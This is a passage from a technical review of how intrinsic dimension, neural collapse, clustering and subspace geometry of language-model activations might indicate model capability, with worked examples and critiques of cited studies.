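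Two related estimators use more neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (MLE) compares the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour with the distance $r_j$ to each closer one. The average difference between their logarithms is the reciprocal of the dimension:

$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}} = \frac{(\log r_k - \log r_1) + \dots + (\log r_k - \log r_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

With $k = 2$, this is TwoNN for a single point. GRIDE, which Cheng and colleagues used, compares the distances to the $k$-th and $k/2$-th neighbours, for instance the 64th and the 32nd. They repeated the estimate at several values of $k$ and chose one around which the result stayed roughly constant. This avoids the smallest distances, where noise dominates, and the largest, where curvature matters.

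Small models and simple tasks cause a problem for these methods because identical inputs produce identical activations, which makes $r_1$ zero and the ratio undefined. This rules out TwoNN for Billa's 16-input parity task. A precise estimate also requires many points, because the median ratio changes little with dimension, from 1.037 in 19 dimensions to 1.032 in 22. The standard error for $n$ independent points in $d$ dimensions is about $d/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for 1,800 points in 20 dimensions.

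### How the dimension changes from layer to layer

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) established how intrinsic dimension changes across the layers of large transformers, mainly using protein and image data. They applied TwoNN to models that fill in missing amino acids and models that predict the next pixel, averaging the activations over all positions to get one point per protein or image. In the protein models, intrinsic dimension rose sharply in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again near the end. The peak rose with model size, from about 20 with 35 million parameters to 25 with 650 million and 32 with 3 billion. The image models had a similar early peak, followed in the larger ones by a second, shallower one. In the image model they followed through training, the profile was flat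 at the start.

Cheng and colleagues found the same rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had 4,096 dimensions available, but the intrinsic dimension was in the tens. Their controls with untrained models and shuffled text indicated that the peak depends on both training and meaningful input. In the Pythia model, the peak grew taller and sharper during training.

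To study the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. At the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering surface features, such as sentence length, but reached roughly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and incoherent meanings. Valeriani and colleagues had placed the most meaningful activations after the peak, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method partly explain this disagreement, since they used the last token and trained classifiers, while the earlier study averaged over tokens and compared nearest neighbours. Neither a low nor a high dimension is therefore, by itself, a sign of meaningful activations.

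The position of the peak is a reasonable candidate for an indicator of model quality, but five models are too few to establish it. Cheng and colleagues measured quality by surprisal, the average negative log-probability a model gave to the actual next token. Models with an earlier peak had lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower surprisal, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation used 15 points, which were not independent because they came from five models on three text collections. Three of the points came from OPT, whose peak fell between layers 17 and 23, far later than in the other models.

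### What a nearly constant peak can say about ability

Mabrok tested smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia. He measured the activation at every token instead of just the last and collected about 1,800 vectors per layer. The highest intrinsic dimension in any layer after the token embeddings was almost the same in all six models:

| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | MLE peak |
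|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Within each family, the larger model has a slightly higher peak. But Pythia-160M has a higher TwoNN peak than both OPT-1.3B and GPT-2 XL, which has about nine times as many parameters. Mabrok notes that larger models predict this kind of text better, so ranking the six models by TwoNN peak would get some of the order badly wrong. The differences are also small compared with the standard error, which would be about 0.5 if all 1,800 vectors were independent and is probably larger because many came from the same passage.

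Mabrok regards the consistency as evidence of a general pattern in language models, but it could also partly reflect the measurement. These estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions, especially with small samples, so models with different true dimensions could receive similar estimates. Valeriani and colleagues used about 25,000 proteins and found that dimension clearly increased with model size. Their models, data and averaging method all differed from Mabrok's, so comparing the two results does not settle which explanation is right. Repeating the estimate with 1,800, 5,000 and 20,000 vectors from the same model would help settle it.

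The presence of a peak on a particular task might indicate more about capability than its height does. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated intrinsic dimension in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. They also measured accuracy at every layer by multiplying the layer's activation by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the last layer. In the output of the feedforward networks, the dimension rose and then fell only where accuracy climbed well above the baseline. On questions about cause and effect, the fall coincided with the rise in accuracy. On science questions, the profile was flatter, but the sharpest rise in accuracy still came after the peak.

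This is closer to what a capability indicator needs, because the shape depended on whether the model could do the task, but Joshi and colleagues stress that the evidence is correlational. The residual stream changed more smoothly than the feedforward output. In the larger Pythia models they tested on arithmetic, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point, so a rule that accuracy rises after the dimension peaks would fail there.

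The dimension of the final layer's activations was a poor indicator of capability. In the LLaMA family, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets. The correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline. The dimension may therefore separate models that can do a task from models that are guessing, which an accuracy score already does.

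### How the text changes the result

The choice of text can affect intrinsic dimension as much as the choice of model. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared activations at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In ordinary text, nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. This may reflect the variety of words rather than richer meanings, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the team used 25 words of each type, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

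To find the cause, they built 11 datasets, each with 10,000 passages that ended in a noun. One dataset used the same noun 10,000 times, another used 10,000 different nouns once each, and the rest were in between. Activations for the same word usually cluster together. If a word has more examples than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, all those neighbours can come from the word's own cluster, and the estimate describes how the word varies with context. Otherwise some neighbours must be other words, and the estimate starts to describe how the vocabulary is arranged. With $N$ examples and $k$ neighbours, the switch begins when the number of different words reaches:

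$$n_{\text{transition}} = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 examples and 128 neighbours, the estimate should switch from measuring variation within words to measuring variation between them at about 78 words. In the original comparison, each preposition had about 230 examples on average and each noun about four, so the estimate for prepositions mostly measured variation within words, while the estimate for nouns measured variation between them. The formula correctly predicted the switch in all eight models tested, including Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

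Below the transition, adding nouns lowered the estimate. Above it, adding nouns raised the estimate until it levelled off. The mid-layer peak appeared on both sides of the transition, which is good evidence that word variety does not create it. A second, sharper peak near the end of the network appeared only in datasets at the transition. Osman and colleagues explain this late peak as an artefact of same-word clusters loosening in the later layers, so that the estimator switches from measuring one kind of variation to measuring the other partway through the network. The smaller late peaks in other studies may have the same cause.

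These results mean that, in tests on small models, a difference in dimension between two sets of prompts may come from their final words rather than from the tasks. If every prompt is an addition problem that ends in an equals sign, all the activations belong to one token, and the estimate describes how that token's activation varies between problems. Stories cut off at random points instead end in a mixture of common and rare words. Using the same text for every model removes most of the problem, though one model's activations may still cluster more tightly by final word than another's. Researchers can check this by counting how many of each point's neighbours share its final word.

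### Changing the structure of the sentences

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, kept word frequencies fixed and varied how words combined. Their template for 17-word sentences had 12 slots, such as nationality, job, colour and animal, each with 50 possible words. In one dataset, they filled every slot independently, which gave 12 free choices per sentence. In the others, they tied two, three or four neighbouring slots together, so that a particular colour might occur only with a particular animal, which left six, four or three free choices. As a control for each dataset, they shuffled the words within every sentence, which removed the meaning but kept the same words together. They gave five samples of 10,000 sentences from each to Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and to Llama and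 Mistral models.

The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed at around 10 regardless of the model's width. But the number of principal directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance grew in proportion to width, with a correlation above 0.99, and reached the thousands. The same comparison on ordinary text from the Pile gave the same result.

A raw count of linear directions is therefore a poor indicator of ability across models of different widths, because it mostly reflects the width itself. The 99 per cent threshold may be part of the reason, since it counts every direction needed to reach that total, however little variance each one adds. In the worked example, it gave 4, while the participation ratio gave 1.77. Their result does not show that effective rank or participation ratio would grow with width in the same way.

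Lee and colleagues also report that by the end of training, intrinsic dimension reflected the variety of meaningful combinations in the sentences, while linear dimension reflected the variety of word sequences, whether or not they made sense. Early in training, intrinsic dimension had also reflected the variety of word sequences. It changed sharply after about 1,000 training steps, around when the models' scores on language tasks began to rise.

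This suggests a better use for intrinsic dimension than comparing its value between models. A researcher could give one small model several datasets whose sentences are built with known numbers of free choices, and test whether the intrinsic dimension of its activations changes more with those numbers for coherent sentences than for shuffled ones. Using a single model keeps differences between models from affecting the comparison. The test would indicate whether the activations reflect how the sentences are built, which is a narrower question than how capable the model is in general.

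### Do the estimators measure dimension at all?

The most serious objection to these results comes from Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. TwoNN and related estimators were already known to give values that are too low in high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They also argue against the usual defense that an estimate which is always too low can still show where the dimension rises and falls.

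The argument relies on a limit to how much a layer can stretch distances. A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor, which may be very large. The usual components of a network have this property, although attention needs extra conditions, such as a limit on the size of its inputs. A Lipschitz function can flatten a surface into a line but cannot turn a line into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. The estimates do rise in the early layers of nearly every model, including the three language models tested, so they cannot match the true dimension, even allowing for a constant error.

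By the strict definition, the activations at every layer of every language model have an intrinsic dimension of zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many inputs of a given length. Each input produces a single point, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

Both arguments are valid, but they concern dimension in the limit of infinitely small distances, which no experiment with 10,000 points measures. For example, if a few hundred points cover a strip 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide, nearly all their nearest neighbours lie along its length, so TwoNN gives a value near 1. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The strict dimension is 2 throughout, but the cloud's shape at the measured scale has changed. A rising estimate can therefore be informative about a model, even though it is wrong to call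 it a rise in intrinsic dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for what drives the intrinsic dimension estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which lowers their ratio and raises the estimate. For example, if distances of 1 and 2 both increase by 5, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.17. The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is essentially the logarithm of effective rank, matched the estimates most closely, rising and falling across the layers in nearly the same pattern. The models' width is the same in every layer and the average angle between activations changed little, so neither explains why the estimates change. The activations also grew longer with depth, but uniform enlargement would leave the ratios unchanged, so growth alone cannot explain the pattern either.

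The authors conclude that the estimates probably reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, and they recommend reporting entropy alongside them. This is sensible advice for small models, since effective rank is easier to compute and has a clear meaning whenever the sample is large enough to cover the spectrum. But the two measures can follow a similar pattern across the layers of one model without being interchangeable for comparing models. Lee and colleagues found that linear and intrinsic dimension behaved very differently as width increased, although they measured linear dimension with a variance threshold rather than entropy. Until researchers compare effective rank and TwoNN on the same set of small models, a result for one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

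## Measuring how activations cluster

Activations that use the same number of dimensions can be spread evenly or gathered in clusters. Clusters are a plausible sign of ability, since a model has to sort its inputs to predict well. If every context that should continue with "bed" produces an activation in one place, and every context that should continue with "park" produces one somewhere else, choosing the next word is easy. The best-developed measurements of clustering come from research on neural collapse, a pattern researchers first noticed in image classifiers.

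### Neural collapse, property by property

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears in the final-layer activations, which the network uses to score the classes, when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024), the founding study of neural collapse in language models, lists four properties.

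In variability collapse, the activations of all images in a class gather around one point, the class mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, also come to have the same length and the same angle between every pair, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$. In self-duality, the weight vector used to score each class points in the same direction as that class's mean. Finally, the network's classification of an image becomes equivalent to picking the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

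Each token in a language model's vocabulary is a class, and its members are all the contexts that the token follows in the text. The weights for a class are the token's row in the unembedding matrix. These classes differ from the same-word clusters that Osman and colleagues studied, which group activations by the word the model has just read.

### Four conditions that language breaks

A perfectly even arrangement of $C$ class means needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. Each of the 29,233 different tokens in TinyStories is a class, so the arrangement would need at least 29,232 dimensions, and Wu and Papyan's widest models had 1,024. Classes should also be equally common, but the number of examples per token averaged about 16,000, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

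Text does not meet the condition that identical inputs always have the same label. Only about three-quarters of the text sequences that begin with "Once upon a time" continue with a comma. The activation after "time" is identical in every case, so it cannot be at the centre of two classes at once. This ambiguity also rules out the last condition, training past zero error. In any case, most language models are trained on their data only a few times.

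The best arrangement for language may be uneven. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory to contexts with several possible continuations. The ideal arrangement then depends on a table of which tokens can follow which contexts, and the main directions of that table correspond to concepts. Contexts that share many continuations should end up close together, which would lower a model's score on a measure of even spacing.

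### The measures, with a two-class example

Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation for class $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ the average squared distance of its activations from that mean. The standard measure of variability for a pair of classes compares their spread with the distance between their means:

$$V_{c,c'} = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2}$$

Averaging over all pairs of classes gives one number per model, and a lower number means tighter clusters. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart.

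To measure even spread, subtract the average of all class means, $\bar\mu$, from each one and rescale it to length 1, which gives $\hat\mu_c$. The cosine between two classes is then $\hat\mu_c \cdot \hat\mu_{c'}$. When there are too many classes for equal angles, Wu and Papyan test a looser property, hyperspherical uniformity, which means that the class means are spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. They compute

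$$K_{c,c'} = \log \frac{1}{\|\hat\mu_c - \hat\mu_{c'}\|}$$

for every pair and divide the standard deviation of these values by the size of their mean. A low result means an even spread.

Classifier agreement is the fraction of $N$ unseen examples on which the model's top prediction matches the class with the nearest mean:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c\, w_c \cdot h_i = \arg\min_c \|h_i - \mu_c\|\right]$$

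Here $h_i$ is the activation, $w_c$ is the unembedding row for token $c$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. Four contexts that continue with "bed" give the activations (4, 2), (6, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 3), and four that continue with "park" give (3, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −3). The class means are (5, 2) for "bed" and (1, −1) for "park", which are 5 apart. The unembedding rows are (1, 2) for "bed" and (0, −2) for "park".

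| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variability, standard | (1 + 4) ÷ (2 × 25) | 0.1 |
| Variability, Wu and Papyan's version | 0.1 ÷ 25 | 0.004 |
| Cosine between the centred means | (2, 1.5) and (−2, −1.5) point in opposite directions | −1 |
| Self-duality | cosines of 0.89 for "bed" and 0.60 for "park", averaged | 0.75 |
| Classifier agreement | all match except (1, 1) | 7 of 8 |

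The point (1, 1) is nearest to the mean for "park", but the unembedding rows give it a score of 3 for "bed" and −2 for "park". Wu and Papyan introduced a variant called uniform duality, which measures how similar the self-duality cosines are across classes, regardless of their average. For the cosines 0.89 and 0.60, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.20.

Two of these results could be misleading. Neural collapse predicts a cosine of −1 for two classes, but any two different points have a cosine of −1 after centring, so this result is not evidence of collapse. Wu and Papyan's version of variability depends on the scale of the activations as well as their shape. If every activation and class mean doubles in length, the cloud keeps its shape and the standard variability stays at 0.1, but their version falls from 0.004 to 0.001.

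### 230 models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, using 30 architectures with widths from 64 to 1,024 and depths from 1 to 12 layers. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They also varied the number of passes through the data, up to ten, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They computed the class means from about 470 million training tokens and compared each measure with validation loss, the model's average prediction error on unseen stories.

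Larger and longer-trained models were closer to neural collapse on most measures. Variability fit validation loss most closely, with an R² of 0.92, meaning a fitted line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in loss between models. The R² was 0.89 for classifier agreement and 0.84 for hyperspherical uniformity.

None of the models came near full neural collapse. The nearest-mean rule matched the model's own prediction on roughly a third of tokens at best, and the average cosine between class means and unembedding rows was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Widening the models made the angles between class means less equal, the opposite of the trend expected under neural collapse. This measure still had an R² of 0.79 because R² does not depend on the direction of a trend.

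### Twenty-one models of the same size

The 230 models differ in size, which could explain both the tighter clusters and the lower loss. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 models that all had two layers and a width of 768 and differed only in the order of their training data. They then shuffled the results among the models 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an equally strong correlation.

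| Measure | R², 230 models | R², 21 same-sized models | p-value, 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Classifier agreement | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

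Uniform duality had no relation to loss once size was fixed, so it probably looked like a reasonable indicator across the 230 models only because it tracked size. Self-duality was the weakest measure across sizes but remained informative within one size. A researcher who chose between them by their fit across models of different sizes would have wrongly picked uniform duality.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.19 measures the confounding only roughly. R² is a share of the total variation, and models of one size differ little in loss, so the same amount of noise accounts for more of it. But the evidence for variability is weak even by the study's own standard. With seven measures tested, a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007, and only hyperspherical uniformity, self-duality and agreement meet it. The sample of 21 models is also small, and Wu and Papyan caution that the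 result may not carry over to larger models, since all 21 were small and trained on a single pass through the data.

Another problem with agreement is that it depends on the model's answers, which the indicator should not. The class means come from the true next tokens, so the nearest-mean rule is a simple predictor, and it agrees with the model more often when both are right more often. Wu and Papyan note that agreement is not the same as accuracy, but the two are hard to separate. Hyperspherical uniformity does not use the model's predictions, so its 0.49 is the more interesting result.

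Validation loss is also a measure of behaviour. It averages the model's error over every kind of token, from commas to characters' names, so it does not show whether a model has a particular ability. Two models with the same loss could differ in whether they keep track of who is holding the ball. Loss also takes little compute to measure directly, whereas Wu and Papyan needed up to six hours per model to collect activations in one pass over the training data. Loss was their only measure of performance, so their study supports the weak hypothesis for general prediction quality but does not test the strong one.

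### Does variability really fall with scale?

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the variability result in particular. An earlier version of the paper divided by the squared distance twice, as Wu and Papyan did, and found that variability fell by two orders of magnitude as models grew. Abrahao now regards that trend as an artefact of the measure because, as the doubled example illustrates, longer activations lower the result even if the clusters are no tighter.

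The same thing probably happened to some extent in the TinyStories models. In Wu and Papyan's plots, the average logarithm of the class means' length ranges from about 2 to 4, and the logarithm of their variability measure ranges from about −2 to −8. If the distances between means grew in proportion to the lengths, the extra division alone would lower the logarithm of the variability measure by about 4, two-thirds of its range. The average length by itself had an R² of 0.86 with validation loss. These figures aren't enough to tell how much of the 0.92 would remain with the standard formula, but anyone repeating the study should use that formula.

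Abrahao measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the class means into ten categories with an algorithm, k-means, that assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres, then split the total variance into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \sum_c n_c \sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c \|\mu_c - m_{k(c)}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k \|m_k - \mu_G\|^2$$

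Here $n_c$ is the number of examples of token $c$, $m_{k(c)}$ is the mean of the category containing $c$, $N_k$ is the number of examples in category $k$, and $\mu_G$ is the overall mean. The first part is the variation among contexts with the same next token, the second among tokens in a category, and the third among categories. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that do not change when all the activations are scaled by the same factor.

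Except in GPT-2 XL, which had unusual geometry, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, and differences between categories for only 4 to 12 per cent. Neither share rose or fell consistently with model size. The standard variability measure, applied to the ten categories, was 4.6 in Pythia-70M and 8.1 in Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model had looser clusters. In contrast, GPT-2 Large had tighter clusters than GPT-2 Small. Tighter clusters are therefore not a general sign of a larger or better model. These results do not directly contradict Wu and Papyan, because Abrahao compared categories instead of individual tokens and used models trained on general text.

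His paper also proves that the two-class result extends to any number of classes $C$. If the centred class means have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(C-1)$, wherever the points are, so an average near that value is not evidence that the means are evenly spread. Hyperspherical uniformity avoids this problem because it measures the variation between pairs.

K-means has a similar weakness, since it will divide any cloud into ten groups. Abrahao generated random clouds with the same covariance as the real activations but no linguistic structure. The separation between clusters was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large in the real data as in the random clouds. This comparison is strict, because the covariance partly reflects the categories. But it is a much better control than shuffling the labels, which had made the separation look hundreds of times larger than chance.

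### Why a good model should not collapse completely

Some of the spread within clusters is useful information. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she", and the context determines which is right. The model computes the probability of each word from its activation, so if every activation in the category were identical, it would give "he" the same probability every time. To use the context, the model needs different activations when "he" is right than when "she" is.

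Abrahao turns this into a lower limit. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the category's activations from their mean, $\bar q$ the average probability of "he", and $I$ the amount of information that the context provides about the choice. $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' unembedding rows. Then:

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

With $\bar q = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $I = 0.2$ nats (a unit of information), $D$ must be at least 0.2. The proof covers only categories of two tokens. In a direct test on 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the variation in the model's preference was always above the lower limit, typically by a factor of 21, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how much information a model has from this variation.

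The spacing between token means within a category is more informative. In all four models, the means were more widely spaced in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. Information estimates from one model also predicted the spacing in another, with a median rank correlation of 0.76. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it also suggests that the text largely determines it. If good and bad models share the pattern, it is of little use for ranking them.

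Experiments with small artificial languages show that full collapse would erase the similarities between related classes. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers to label inputs such as "dark red, small circle" as RED_CIRCLE. The eight labels are separate tokens, so nothing in them indicates that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Early in training, the activations nevertheless grouped by colour and shape. By the end, the eight classes had moved towards equal spacing, and the similarity between red things had faded. The same sequence occurred in a language with a fixed sentence template and, less completely, in one with nested grammar. The largest models usually had both the clearest early groups and the strongest later collapse.

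The final models would score highest on a measure of neural collapse, though their last layer had lost much of the structure that a researcher studying concepts would look for. Unlike ordinary language models, these models were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times. Abrahao found that in the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose early in training, fell, and then partly recovered in most sizes, while prediction improved throughout. The same share can therefore occur at two very different levels of ability.

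### Clusters that form from layer to layer

Neural collapse concerns only the last layer, but the vectors for tokens in a text can also cluster as they pass through the network. Attention tends to cause this because it adds a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. For example, if half of each of the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is added to the other, the results are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are only 37 degrees apart. Geshkovski and colleagues proved in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* that in a simplified transformer with no learned attention weights, all the tokens eventually converge on a single point, typically after forming several temporary clusters. Token clusters in a trained model are therefore weak evidence of ability unless they differ from those in an untrained copy.

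Clusters of whole prompts are easier to interpret, because each prompt has known labels. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave models from the Llama and Mistral families 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Their clustering method estimates the density of points around each activation and treats each density peak as a cluster. It merges two peaks if the dip between them is small enough to be due to chance, so researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

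The adjusted Rand index measured how closely the clusters matched the questions' subjects or answer letters. It counts the pairs of questions that the clusters and the labels both put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance, so that 0 means a match no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

Llama3-8b was about equally accurate with five solved examples in the prompt (65.1 per cent) and after fine-tuning (64.8 per cent), but its activations clustered very differently. The five examples raised the match between clusters and subjects in the early layers from below 0.27 to 0.82. Fine-tuning produced clusters in the later layers that matched the answer letters at about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for the five-example prompts.

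A researcher judging by answer clusters would have wrongly concluded that only the fine-tuned model could answer the questions. Llama3-70b is an even clearer counterexample. Without examples, the match between its clusters and the answers fell to about 0.05 in the last layers, but it answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Doimo and colleagues explain that a model can put each activation on the correct side of a boundary without producing a separate peak for each answer. Peaks sharpen when activations move away from the boundary as the model becomes more confident. Answer clusters may therefore reflect confidence and training method more than knowledge.

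The subject clusters may have a simpler cause. Doimo and colleagues drew their solved examples from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on one subject probably shared the same five examples, and activations from nearly identical text tend to be close. They also suggest that more accurate models group subjects better when prompts contain no examples. They compare the two Llama3 models, which score above 62 per cent, with the others, which they put below 56. But Llama2-70b, which is not a Llama3 model, scores 65.5 per cent in their table, so it fits neither group. The smallest model they tested has 7 billion parameters, and smaller models may behave differently.

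### Clusters of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable topic or concept. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features that occur together also point in similar directions, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters.

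Researchers ran 50,000 documents through a language model and grouped features that were often active within the same 256 tokens, without using the features' directions. When they divided the features into two groups, one contained mainly features for code and mathematics, and the other mainly features for English text. A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction alone, far better than it could with random directions. The difference was 74 standard deviations, which rules out chance, but its size mostly reflects the large number of features and does not mean that the groups are sharply separated.

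The groups indicate that the model represents code differently from English prose. A model could do that by recognising brackets and indentation, without being able to write a working program. A more useful test would compare models that can do a task with models that cannot, to see whether only the capable ones have a distinct group of features for it. Each model would need its own autoencoder. Training two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds would show how much the groups vary without any change in the model's ability.

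## Finding subspaces and shapes that carry specific information

Researchers can look for where a particular piece of information is in the activations and what shape it has there. This is more specific than counting dimensions or measuring clustering, which doesn't show what information the activations contain. Two models could each use 20 dimensions, one to represent who is holding the ball and the other to distinguish kinds of punctuation. For a few tasks, researchers can work out the shape of the information on paper before looking at any model.

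### Directions, subspaces and superposition

The simplest way for a model to represent a feature, or property of the text, is as a direction. If a model adds a multiple of one fixed vector to its activation whenever a story turns sad, the activation's position along that vector shows how sad the story is. Some information takes more than one number to describe. A place on a map takes two, so it occupies a subspace of at least two dimensions.

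A 64-wide model has only 64 perpendicular directions, and even children's stories involve more than 64 things worth tracking. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The standard picture comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. They trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and rebuild the list from it:

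$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when the features were usually active. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the readout is cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative $b$ removes the 0.31. The readout can be wrong when two features are active together. If they are 144 degrees apart, it is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the inactive feature between them.

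In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) argue that whether features exclude each other matters more than how rare they are. For example, the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob, so the representations of the two names can overlap without confusion. Huang and Hahn trained the same kind of network, with 12 dimensions, on 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. Features in the same group overlapped, but features from different groups were always perpendicular, and each group took up five dimensions. The network therefore represented 40 features in ten dimensions, which shows that a model can track many more features than the number of dimensions it uses.

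### Circles in modular addition

Section one's question about which month comes four after November has a geometric solution. Place the months around a circle at intervals of 30 degrees, with November at 330. Four months is a turn of 120 degrees, which leads to 450, or 90 after a full turn, and that is March. A network can make this turn with multiplication and addition alone:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

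Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a trained model in 2023, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. The model memorised those pairs first and only much later, and quite suddenly, began to answer unseen ones correctly. In the finished model, the vectors for the numbers lay on circles with five different frequencies. At frequency $k$, counting up by one turns the point by $k/113$ of a full circle. The model's score for a candidate answer $c$ to $a+b$ was roughly a weighted sum of

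$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over the five values of $k$. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. One slow circle would be nearly useless, because at $k=1$ an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998. With equal weights and frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer gets 5 and an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

From this they derived two progress measures, which track the hidden solution during training. Restricted loss is the model's prediction error when researchers keep only the parts of its output scores that vary at the five frequencies. A low value means the circles are enough to answer correctly. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when researchers remove only those five frequencies. It is low while the model relies on memorised answers and rises as the model comes to depend on the circles. Restricted loss began to fall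 and excluded loss began to rise before accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

This comes close to what the strong hypothesis requires. Two checkpoints can both answer every training question correctly and fail on new ones, yet contain different amounts of the general solution. But Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished model, and models trained from other seeds use different ones. A researcher with only an unfinished checkpoint would need to search for the frequencies, with a greater risk of finding some by chance.

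### Belief states in a three-state process

A hidden Markov process produces tokens from a hidden state that changes at random. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. Simplex, an organisation that studies how training data shape a network's representations, argues that any system trained to predict the next token should maintain a belief state.

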